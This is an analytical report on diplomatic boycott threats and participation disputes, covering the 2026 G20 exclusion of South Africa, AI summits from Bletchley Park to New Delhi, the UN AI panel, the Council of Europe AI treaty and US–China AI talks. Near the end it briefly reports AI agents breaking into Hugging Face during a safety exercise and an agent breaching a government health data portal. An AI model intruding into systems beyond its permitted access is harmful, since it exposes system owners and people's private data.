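None of them made their own attendance depend on South Africa's, and South Africa did not ask them to. SABC News (2026) reported that its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said the country would not attend without an invitation and would not call for a boycott. By late October its ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, said the country had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the next host, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026).

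South Africa was probably sensible not to call for a boycott. Most members had their own business with Trump, and if they had ignored the call, it would have shown how little they valued South Africa's seat. South Africa also had to wait only a year for the next host. Cuba returned to the Summits of the Americas in a similar way, when a friendlier host invited it.

On 2 December 2026 Rubio said he expected 34 countries at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, including the core members and 12 to 14 observers, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). The African Union will be the only African member present. The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026) reported that Washington has not invited the heads of any international organisations, saying the summit is for the leaders of sovereign states.

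Washington invited President Vladimir Putin, but he is not going. Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation instead, according to Sega's *САЩ не поканиха Украйна на Г-20*, even though he objected more formally than any other minister to South Africa's exclusion. Sega also reports that Trump and Xi plan to meet at the summit. By 20 November, eight days after Washington announced Xi's trip, Beijing had not confirmed it. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has confirmed that he will attend, Diario Las Américas reported.

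If the leaders adopt a declaration in Miami, the United States will be in an awkward position, because a year ago it denied that the G20 could reach a consensus without one of its members.

### Why France did better

| Dispute | Demand | Did the government stay away? | What the others could do without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Communities, 1965–66 | A farm deal, then protection from majority votes | Yes, for seven months | Routine business only | No written veto, but something close to one in practice |
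| Missile talks, 1983 | No American missiles in western Europe | Yes, for over 15 months | Deploy the missiles | Soviet Union returned with the missiles in place |
| Bali, 2007 | Emission figures in the text | No | Hold the Honolulu meeting, with less to show for it | Figures replaced by a footnote |
| G20, 2025 | No declaration presented as a consensus | Yes, as it had already announced | Adopt the declaration | Declaration adopted |

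Consensus rules do not explain why France's boycott did better than the other two. The Soviet Union could block any treaty, and the G20 works by consensus, yet both boycotts failed. France did better even though the treaty was taking away its veto. The unanimity rule also worked against France in one respect, because France could not revise the treaty unless the other five members agreed.

Time pressure explains when these disputes ended better than it explains who won them. The Bali compromise came as the conference ran out of time, but both sides were in a hurry. The French elections put pressure on de Gaulle, and the growing number of American missiles put pressure on Moscow. De Gaulle and Moscow had each expected their opponents to feel the delay more.

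The other governments were united in all three boycotts. The Five signed their pact, NATO went ahead with its deployment, and nearly all the G20's members adopted the declaration. Unity limited what France got, since de Gaulle had hoped to deal with the Five one at a time, but it can't explain why he got anything.

Dispensability fits these cases better. The Five could meet without France, but a common market without its most powerful member was hardly worth having. NATO could deploy missiles without Soviet help, and the G20 could adopt a non-binding declaration without the United States, even if the text carried less weight. It would be circular to call France indispensable just because the others gave way, but the Five had already gone months without taking a major decision before they settled. The first Pershings, by contrast, reached West Germany within a day of the vote.

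Some targets also had more to lose by giving in. The Five could accept an unwritten limit on majority voting, partly because they too feared being outvoted. NATO would have had to abandon a four-year-old decision and accept that many of the SS-20s would stay in place. South Africa would have had to give up the main outcome of its summit, and the Americans still would not have come.

The United States sent delegates to Bali in 2007 and, with a few allies, kept emission figures out of a text that nearly everyone else wanted. It sent no one to the Johannesburg summit in 2025, and the climate language went through over Argentina's objections. Other governments had a stronger reason to accommodate Washington in 2007 because they wanted it in a future treaty. But its delegates at Bali could also refuse each new draft, while in 2025 it could rely only on a note sent a week before the summit.

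## Have governments used boycott threats at AI summits, at the UN and in AI treaty talks?

No government appears to have publicly threatened to boycott a multilateral AI meeting unless others met a specific demand, though governments have refused to sign AI declarations, voted against a UN panel on AI and sent junior officials to AI meetings. Two cases come close. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States pressed for changes to the declaration, did not get them and did not sign. In the Council of Europe's treaty talks, other governments loosened the text partly because they wanted the United States to join. Diplomats may have made private threats that nobody reported.

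### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain limited the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. It invited China, and Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

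Truss could embarrass Sunak, but she had no delegation to withhold, and no government is on record saying it would stay away if China came. Britain also gave wary governments little reason to make that threat, because it divided the summit and they could attend both days without discussing safety tests in front of Chinese officials. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the first day, and China signed the closing declaration. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to discuss safety tests on new models.

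Several leaders stayed away from the Bletchley summit, and Italy was the only G7 country besides Britain, the host, to send its head of government. None of the absent leaders had made a demand. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement, and it did not say publicly what change would have secured its signature.

### Paris, February 2025

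France invited far more people to its AI summit than Britain had to its own, and more than 1,000 came, from over 100 countries. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the closing statement, including China but not the United States or Britain.

The Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. They had pushed to remove such language, according to a Times article that Storyfa reposted, but France left it in. The draft of 30 January, which Transformer's *Leaked* printed in full, already had "Inclusive and Sustainable" in its title and "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet" among its priorities. On 7 February, three days before the summit, EU officials circulated the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People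 and the Planet* (2025) with what they called a minor update in the title. The final statement, as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, also includes the sustainability priority.

The United States therefore made a demand, was refused and withheld its signature. No known statement linked the signature to the demand, but French diplomats hardly needed one, since Transformer's reporters had read the draft and judged that American officials were unlikely to sign. The United States probably made a tacit threat, and it was credible. The threat was only of a partial boycott, because Vice President JD Vance came to Paris and gave a speech.

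The threat was ineffective, probably because France did not need the American signature. President Emmanuel Macron wanted attention and investment for French AI, and announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments. None of that depended on who signed a non-binding statement. Removing the disputed phrases could also have annoyed some governments that did sign. Heise's *AI summit in Paris* reports that France afterwards tried to play down the statement's importance, as one would expect of a host that had decided to proceed without the Americans.

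Britain's refusal is harder to explain. A government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The day before, the science minister, Peter Kyle, had said that Britain "was in negotiations", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. British officials may therefore have asked for specific changes, but if they did, nobody has published them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the text.

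Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. Downing Street denied it, and a spokesperson said that officials "were not aware of the US reasons or position". That claim is hard to take literally, since the American objections were already public. But Britain said it wanted the text to be clearer about global governance, while the United States said it wanted less global governance, so France could not easily have met both demands with one revision.

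Vance also made two smaller gestures. He left an official dinner just before China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak, Worldcrunch reported, and after his own speech he did not stay to hear the next speaker, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. His exits showed what he thought of China and the EU, but he asked for nothing in either case, so nobody could have kept him there by meeting a demand.

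### New Delhi, February 2026

A year later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, led the American delegation, and it signed. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and he called concerns such as climate and equity obsessions that become excuses for bureaucracy. But he set no condition for American participation, and he spent much of the speech offering other countries American chips, models and finance.

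Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund have endorsed the declaration, according to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The endorsers include the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Iran and Israel. India had waited for more names. On the summit's last day, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.

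So many rivals could sign the New Delhi text because it commits them to very little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. In six places the signatories only "take note of" a project, which in diplomatic usage means they acknowledge it without approving it. The words "inclusive", "sustainable" and "safety" do not appear. The Paris draft listed UN resolutions and other international frameworks by name and reaffirmed the plan for a UN dialogue and scientific panel. The New Delhi text mentions only "existing international and other initiatives" and adds a reference to respecting national sovereignty.

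DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and that some provisions appear to have been softened "under external pressure". These changes are close to those Washington had wanted in Paris, but the analysis does not identify who applied the pressure.

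Whoever got the name changed did so early. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already contains the new name. It predates the summit by more than a week and differs from the final text only in spelling, grammar and punctuation. Nobody, therefore, won a change to the wording by threatening to walk out of the summit, and Kratsios's speech cannot have influenced it.

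There are two plausible explanations for the softer text. The first is that India wanted an American signature and avoided words the United States was likely to reject. India had co-chaired the Paris summit and had seen what happened to a declaration that the United States disliked. The American refusal in Paris, which did not soften that declaration, would then have softened the New Delhi text without a new threat. The second is that India may have had its own reasons to write about access and growth. It was hosting the first of these summits in a developing country, and it was courting American investment. But Prime Minister Narendra Modi made inclusivity a central theme of his own speech, so the omission of that word from the text is the best sign that India gave something up.

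The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support for some projects that it thought would duplicate the UN's work. This is an unusually precise partial boycott, and the declaration's repeated use of "take note of" made it easy. China signed but sent few people. The summit fell in the same week as Chinese New Year, so this may not have been a snub to India.

### The UN's scientific panel

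The United States did not use an early chance to oppose the UN's two AI bodies. The resolution that set them up, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), passed without a vote on 26 August 2025, though any member could have asked for one. Fear of standing alone does not explain why the United States did not oppose it, because at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations.

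The United States objected six months later, when the Assembly met to appoint the scientific panel's 40 members. The American representative asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

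The American representative opposed the panel openly but made no threat. She objected to it "as currently constituted" but did not describe a version she would accept, and she urged the UN to go back to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The other members could have satisfied her only by giving up the panel.

Ukraine's complaint was much narrower. It supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to a Russian state-owned bank. The Assembly could have met that objection by replacing one person. Ukraine could have threatened to boycott the panel unless he was replaced, but it only abstained and explained why.

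A boycott of the panel would have been difficult in any case, because its members serve in a personal capacity and governments hold no seats on it. A government can refuse to supply data or ignore the annual report, but the panel's scientists can still write the report.

### Working-level attendance in Geneva

The United States kept up its public opposition until the Global Dialogue began. On 25 June 2026, eleven days before the Geneva meeting, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported his speech as a rejection of a global framework. The United States still sent a representative to Geneva, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office.

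By sending an adviser instead of a minister, the United States kept most of the benefits of attending. Strickland delivered the American message on adoption, economic growth and liberty, and her colleagues could hear what others were planning. The United States also avoided suggesting that it accepted the UN's role. If the Dialogue later produces something Washington dislikes, American officials can say that no American minister took part.

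The benefits the United States gave up are harder to measure. A minister can make an offer on the spot and meet other ministers as an equal, which an adviser usually cannot do. The United States might also have won allies. In the consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Kratsios had offered this kind of help in New Delhi, and a more senior American could have repeated the offer in front of all 193 member states.

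The United States also gave up some leverage, though probably not much. It could have promised the co-chairs that it would send a minister if they moved safety down the agenda, and threatened to send nobody if they did not. As far as is known, it made neither the promise nor the threat. By sending a low-level delegation without asking for anything in return, it showed the organisers that they could expect the Americans to attend next time whatever was on the programme.

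However, Washington seemed to want the Dialogue not to exist, and the organisers could not have given it that. They also had reason to want more from the United States than a speech. According to the scientific panel's first report, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. The UN can hold a dialogue on AI without the United States, but the governments taking part would have little control over the technology they were discussing, and a junior American delegation does not solve that problem.

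The members will probably have a more concrete dispute in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue's mandate covers no session after that, so a government that opposes the Dialogue can ask the others not to renew the mandate, a demand they could grant. But the General Assembly can decide by majority, and a threat to stay away would not stop a majority as large as the one in February 2026.

### The Council of Europe treaty

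The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the clearest case of a government changing a text by taking part in writing it. The United States joined the negotiations as an observer, so it could argue over the draft but not vote on its final adoption. At its request, governments drafted the text in a group that excluded civil society organisations, because the United States did not want to show outsiders its negotiating positions.

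The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies, as the European Commission wanted. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, wanted it to cover public authorities and let each country decide whether to include companies. Some other governments outside the EU supported the US position.

Under the compromise, every country that joins must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks from all other private activity "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the treaty. To do this, it can apply the treaty's obligations directly to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it has to declare which it will do. A government that prefers voluntary standards for its AI companies can therefore join and argue that those standards are appropriate measures.

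No American official seems to have said in public that the United States would refuse to join if the treaty covered companies in full, but negotiators could easily infer it. The United States had no general law on private AI, and an administration that accepted such obligations would have needed Congress to pass one. An American diplomat could therefore say truthfully that the United States would be unable to join on those terms. That would be a warning rather than a threat, but the other negotiators had the same reason to take it seriously.

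The American position was credible because the United States was better off staying out than joining a treaty it could not implement. It was effective because the other negotiators valued the American signature. They could have adopted the treaty without it, but if no major AI power outside Europe had signed, the treaty would have looked like a European document, and Europe already had the EU's AI Act.

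The United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, in September 2024. But a signature does not bind a country until it ratifies, and four months later a new administration took office that rejects global governance of AI. The other governments had already loosened the text to secure American participation, and they could not get the stricter version back. Treaty negotiators could in principle write a clause that applied only after certain countries had ratified. Summit hosts have a simpler option, because they can make a change to the agenda conditional on a minister attending.

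The American position probably determined how far the compromise went, but the other governments had several reasons to seek one. The freedom to choose how to deal with companies may also have helped Canada and Japan, which signed in February 2025, and some European governments may have welcomed it too.

### Military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain have lost the support of the United States and China. About 60 countries, including both of them, endorsed the first call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 endorsed its declaration. The United States and China were among those that declined.

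The A Coruña declaration set out 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not support it, and neither appears to have named a change to the text that would have changed its position, so these were partial boycotts without a condition.

Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration about two weeks later. The subject probably made the difference, since neither text was binding. A government can promise to take note of a charter on access to AI without changing anything it does, but critics can cite a published principle on weapons against its next military programme. The two countries may also have preferred to deal with each other directly, as they did later that year.

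The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva run under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. Russia has used this rule repeatedly, mostly while attending the talks. In November 2018 its objections led the members to cut the next year's talks from ten days to seven. In March 2022, shortly after it invaded Ukraine, it refused to approve the agenda and complained that travel restrictions kept its experts from attending, so the other delegations had to spend the session in informal discussion.

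In the 2022 case, which resembles a participation dispute, Russia did not threaten to stay away, because it would have lost the power to block the agenda. A delegation of any rank can use that power if it has instructions to object.

When many states wanted to begin negotiating a treaty in December 2021, Russia, the United States and India opposed it. None of the three had to leave the talks to prevent this, because the group could not start negotiating without their agreement. In 2023 the members agreed that the group should draft elements of a possible instrument, but they left open whether it would be a treaty.

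Supporters of a treaty have responded by taking the issue to the General Assembly, where Russia cannot block them. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed, to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. But the Assembly cannot make those three states accept a treaty, and rules on autonomous weapons would be much less useful if the states that build the most advanced of these weapons did not join.

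### Refusals with nothing to concede

| Event | Public demand | Was a boycott threatened? | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | None from a government | No | China attended and signed |
| Paris, 2025: United States | None, though it reportedly pressed for different wording | Not in public | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris, 2025: Britain | None specific | Not in public | Attended, did not sign |
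| New Delhi, 2026: United States | None | No | Attended and signed |
| UN scientific panel, 2026: United States | None that would have kept the panel | No | Forced a vote and lost |
| Geneva Dialogue, 2026: United States | None | No | Sent a working-level delegation |
| Council of Europe, 2022–24: United States | Freedom to choose how to treat companies | Implied at most | Negotiated and signed |
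| A Coruña, 2026: United States and China | None | No | Attended, did not sign |
| Autonomous weapons talks, 2022: Russia | Access for its experts | No | Attended and blocked the agenda |

An American boycott of UN talks on AI is easy to believe, because the current administration has said many times that it rejects global governance. It would lose little at home by staying away, and might gain. But the same position makes a conditional threat nearly useless. A host will not rewrite its agenda for a government that objects to the whole meeting, because it expects that government to stay away or send an adviser whatever is on the agenda.

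Conditional threats may be so rare in the table because governments that dislike an AI forum altogether have nothing to ask for, and those with a specific complaint can usually pursue it more easily by attending. Most of the texts these forums produce are also non-binding, so a government that fails to get its way can decline to sign and carry on as before.

The American rejection is not total, however. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that by signing in New Delhi, the United States may have shown some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. Later events support this reading. In September 2026 the United States proposed AI guidelines to the G20, and all the participating governments, including China and Russia, endorsed them, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules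 on AI, emerging tech*. The guidelines are non-binding, and one of them is to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

A host can therefore read "we reject global governance" as fairly precise instructions to keep the text voluntary, create no new institution and leave out vocabulary that Washington dislikes. India's declaration does all three, whether or not India intended to follow those instructions. But a text written this way commits nobody to much, and a host that wants rules on dangerous AI systems may decide that Washington's signature is not worth weakening the text.

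Sending a low-level delegation may also achieve more than a boycott, since even a junior official can work on the text. American negotiators changed the Council of Europe treaty this way, as they had changed the Bali text in 2007, and the clause they won still shapes the obligations of every country that joins the treaty.

These examples show that negotiating is valuable, but they are weaker evidence that sending junior officials is, because the American delegations in those talks had clear instructions and a government that might join the result. Strickland spoke in Geneva in 2026 at a meeting made up largely of plenary discussions, and there is no sign that the remarks changed a text. A junior official has the most influence where one objection can stop a decision, as in the autonomous weapons talks. Where other governments can decide by majority, or can publish a declaration without her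 country's name, they need a reason to listen to her, and the best one is a belief that her government will take part if they do.

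## Do conditions and walkout threats work in the US–China talks on AI?

Either the United States or China can end their talks on AI by staying away. China came closest to threatening this on 30 August 2026, when Yuyuan Tantian published terms. Washington did not meet them, but Beijing joined the talks about three weeks later. China broke off related talks on nuclear arms control in 2024, but did not get what it had asked for there either.

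### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Each government issued its own account afterwards, but they published no joint statement and no date for a second round.

A second round never took place under President Joe Biden, and neither government has fully explained why. The delay doesn't seem to have been a boycott, since China still promised another round "at a suitable time" in its account of the August 2024 visit to Beijing by Biden's national security adviser. More likely, the two sides had come to Geneva to discuss different things, and neither was in a hurry to meet again before an American election. They could still agree on narrow issues. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans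 must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, though little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

Trump and Xi agreed to launch a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, despite bad relations over technology. The Standard reports that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and that Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. But both governments also had a new worry about the misuse of AI models. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it, and Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors.

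### The arms control talks China suspended

On 17 July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, China's foreign ministry said it had stopped discussing a new round of consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation. The previous round took place in Washington in November 2023. The ministry blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan and said Washington must respect China's core interests and create the conditions for dialogue.

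Beijing announced the suspension and the condition together, so Washington had no chance to prevent the suspension by conceding first. The suspension still shows that China will give up security talks over Taiwan. China also lost little by suspending these consultations. The United States wanted them more, because it hoped to learn about China's fast-growing arsenal. China had far fewer warheads and saw less to gain from openness.

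The United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, including a package worth about $2 billion that October. US law provides for such sales, and successive presidents have approved them for decades. Washington was unlikely to give them up for consultations that had been held only once. The threat to stay away until the sales stopped was credible but ineffective.

China had cut off much more in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It cancelled talks on military safety at sea and suspended climate talks, among others. The climate talks resumed within months, and the military talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The US did not publicly promise to prevent another visit in either case.

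Both suspensions were about Taiwan. China has tended to answer chip controls with trade restrictions of its own. When Biden tightened the controls in December 2024, for example, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for semiconductors and military equipment. Whoever hosts the AI talks should therefore worry more about an American arms sale to Taiwan than about a new chip rule, even though the chip rule has much more to do with AI.

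### Did Washington meet the August conditions?

American and Chinese officials held the September AI talks as part of their eighth round of trade talks, which ran from 20 to 23 September in New York and Washington. Bessent called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful", CNA (2026) reported. On 24 September Trump and Xi met at the White House. The incident channel and the AI Dialogue were part of an eight-point consensus, alongside a $30 billion tariff-cutting arrangement and a new trade council, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

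The two governments described the September talks differently. China's commerce ministry said the AI Dialogue had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The American administration said the inaugural talks would take place in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The August post had ruled out only "substantive" discussions, so Beijing could have used the American description to argue that nothing substantive had begun, but it announced a first session instead.

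| The August terms | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| American AI firms answer to the same safety rules | Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and in November that he and Xi would have "joint guardrails" |
| They answer to the same disclosure rules | The governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| They answer to the same auditing rules | Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release |
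| All participants jointly separate security threats from competition | The United States tightened its chip controls on its own |
| No "substantive" talks until Washington has shown that its firms answer to the same rules | China announced a first session within about three weeks |

Washington did not meet Beijing's terms before the talks began. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails. He showed this reluctance at the same September summit that endorsed the dialogue. Beijing therefore dropped the terms as a condition for talking.

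Some of the subjects stayed on the agenda. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before an incident channel could work. If Washington wrote such a rule, Beijing would get part of the disclosure that the August post demanded. But the post would deserve little credit, because fear of incidents is reason enough to set up the channel, and Bessent had already proposed a protocol on dangerous models in May.

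Beijing could also say that it had reinterpreted the terms. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity. "Reciprocity" might be a polite way of saying "the same rules", but in the remarks Yeni Şafak reported, Guo did not ask the United States to do anything before the next meeting.

Because the terms came from a media account, Beijing could easily drop them, so the post did not commit China to staying away. American officials could also infer that Beijing was not trying to convince them it would refuse to talk, since it could have used the foreign ministry, which holds a press conference nearly every weekday.

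The post may have served another purpose by telling Chinese readers that their government would not simply accept American ideas about AI safety, and by testing whether Washington would offer anything. Washington offered nothing, but Beijing lost very little. The retreat is therefore weak evidence of what China would do if its foreign ministry set a condition. The July 2024 suspension is better evidence, even though it concerned another subject.

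### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Chinese companies had been legally renting Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence before providing large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). It also requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

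Bessent had pushed for this action for months and got it hours before he left for Asia with Trump, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. He leads the American side in the AI talks and was also a main advocate of the measure that China most disliked, which gave Beijing a reason to call off the talks if it wanted one.

China's commerce ministry did make a conditional threat the next day. "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures", it said, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also said that the rule went against deals between the two leaders. This time the threat came from a ministry and the demand was fairly clear. But the ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be or when they would begin, so it too could retreat without much embarrassment. It did not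 threaten the AI talks. It asked Washington to settle the dispute through dialogue, which suggests that China was not about to walk out.

Xi then broke nearly five decades of precedent by welcoming Trump at the airport, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. As host of APEC, China could hardly boycott the summit, but it could have given Trump a cooler welcome or left AI out of its account of the two leaders' meeting. Instead, the account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI.

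The Shenzhen talks produced statements on AI but few details. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent went further and described an agreement to keep a human involved in any major military operation, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech outlet Volný, adds that the Chinese account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and that Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

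Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced the "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change, because he had previously argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. It was closer to the August terms than anything he had said before, but he made it after the talks had begun, and the guardrails would apply to both countries.

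Relations have been mixed since then. On 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States, several days before the deadline. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. Beijing asked for dialogue and reserved the right to act. On 30 November Washington warned American companies about growing risks in China, and China's commerce ministry then accused it of "malicious smearing", as WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported.

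Military officials kept meeting. A working group on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, two days after the chip rule, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The group is part of the maritime talks that China cancelled in 2022. The next round of the AI Dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear from public reports whether it took place.

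### What a collapse would cost

If either government left the talks, both would lose the chance to ask questions during an AI incident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Washington would also lose a chance to learn how Chinese developers test their models, and Beijing would lose a regular meeting with an official who helps shape American chip policy.

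Either country can end the talks by leaving, but both could keep building AI without them. A threat to leave is therefore only as strong as the value the other side places on the talks.

Suppose the AI talks are worth 2 to each government, and Washington would lose 10 by withdrawing the November chip rule. Washington would refuse to withdraw the rule even if it were certain that China would otherwise leave, because it would lose only 2 from a walkout. China could use the threat to win a smaller concession, such as an extra agenda item that would leave Washington worse off by 1.

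Putting AI inside the trade talks changes this calculation. Suppose the trade truce, under which the two countries have cut tariffs and paused some export controls, is worth 12 to each of them. If Beijing threatened to abandon the trade talks as well, Washington would risk losing 14, and would withdraw the chip rule if it thought the chance of a walkout was at least 10/14, or about 71%. But Beijing would also lose 14 by leaving, so its threat would be much harder to believe.

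Combining the two subjects also means a quarrel over tariffs could now end the AI talks even if neither government had a complaint about AI. The truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Why has neither side left?

One explanation for China's restraint is that it needs chips more than it needs talks. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. Losing access to computing power abroad could quickly set back Chinese developers. The Ukrainian site Fraza, citing Reuters, reported that the Chinese developer Z.AI may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027, and that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its large models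 to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access.

Beijing needs chips, but threatening to leave the talks may not help it get them. American officials say that export controls are not up for negotiation, and Trump's advisers disagree about how strict those controls should be. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured fewer restrictions than Bessent did, and Trump has listened to both. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option". If she is right, a Chinese walkout would weaken the people in Washington who are most willing to sell chips to China, so Beijing's need for chips is a reason to stay in the talks.

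China's need for chips also depends on which ones are on offer. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, as they tried to build up their own chip industry. Permission to buy more H200s might therefore be worth less to Beijing than renewed access to the better chips its companies had been renting.

Another view is that Washington's lead in AI makes it indifferent to the talks. The timing of the chip rule supports this view, since an administration that dreaded a Chinese walkout would probably have waited a week. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution draws almost the opposite conclusion, telling The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions on AI. The two views are compatible if Trump likes the talks but would not give up much to keep them. In that case,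 a Chinese threat to walk out would be ineffective even if it were credible.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. He thought the modest September results might be near the limit of what the current relationship allows, according to VOA.

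Fear of accidents may also keep both sides talking. In 2026, autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo thinks an incident channel could be useful even when tension is high. That would help explain why both governments stayed interested in one while they argued about chips.

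However, fear of accidents did not stop China from cancelling the military maritime talks in 2022, which exist to prevent ships and aircraft from colliding. An accident at sea was a more familiar danger than a rogue AI agent, yet Beijing still considered it less important than responding to Pelosi's visit. Xi also has reasons unrelated to AI to avoid a crisis, including a Communist Party congress in 2027 at which he is expected to seek a fourth term.

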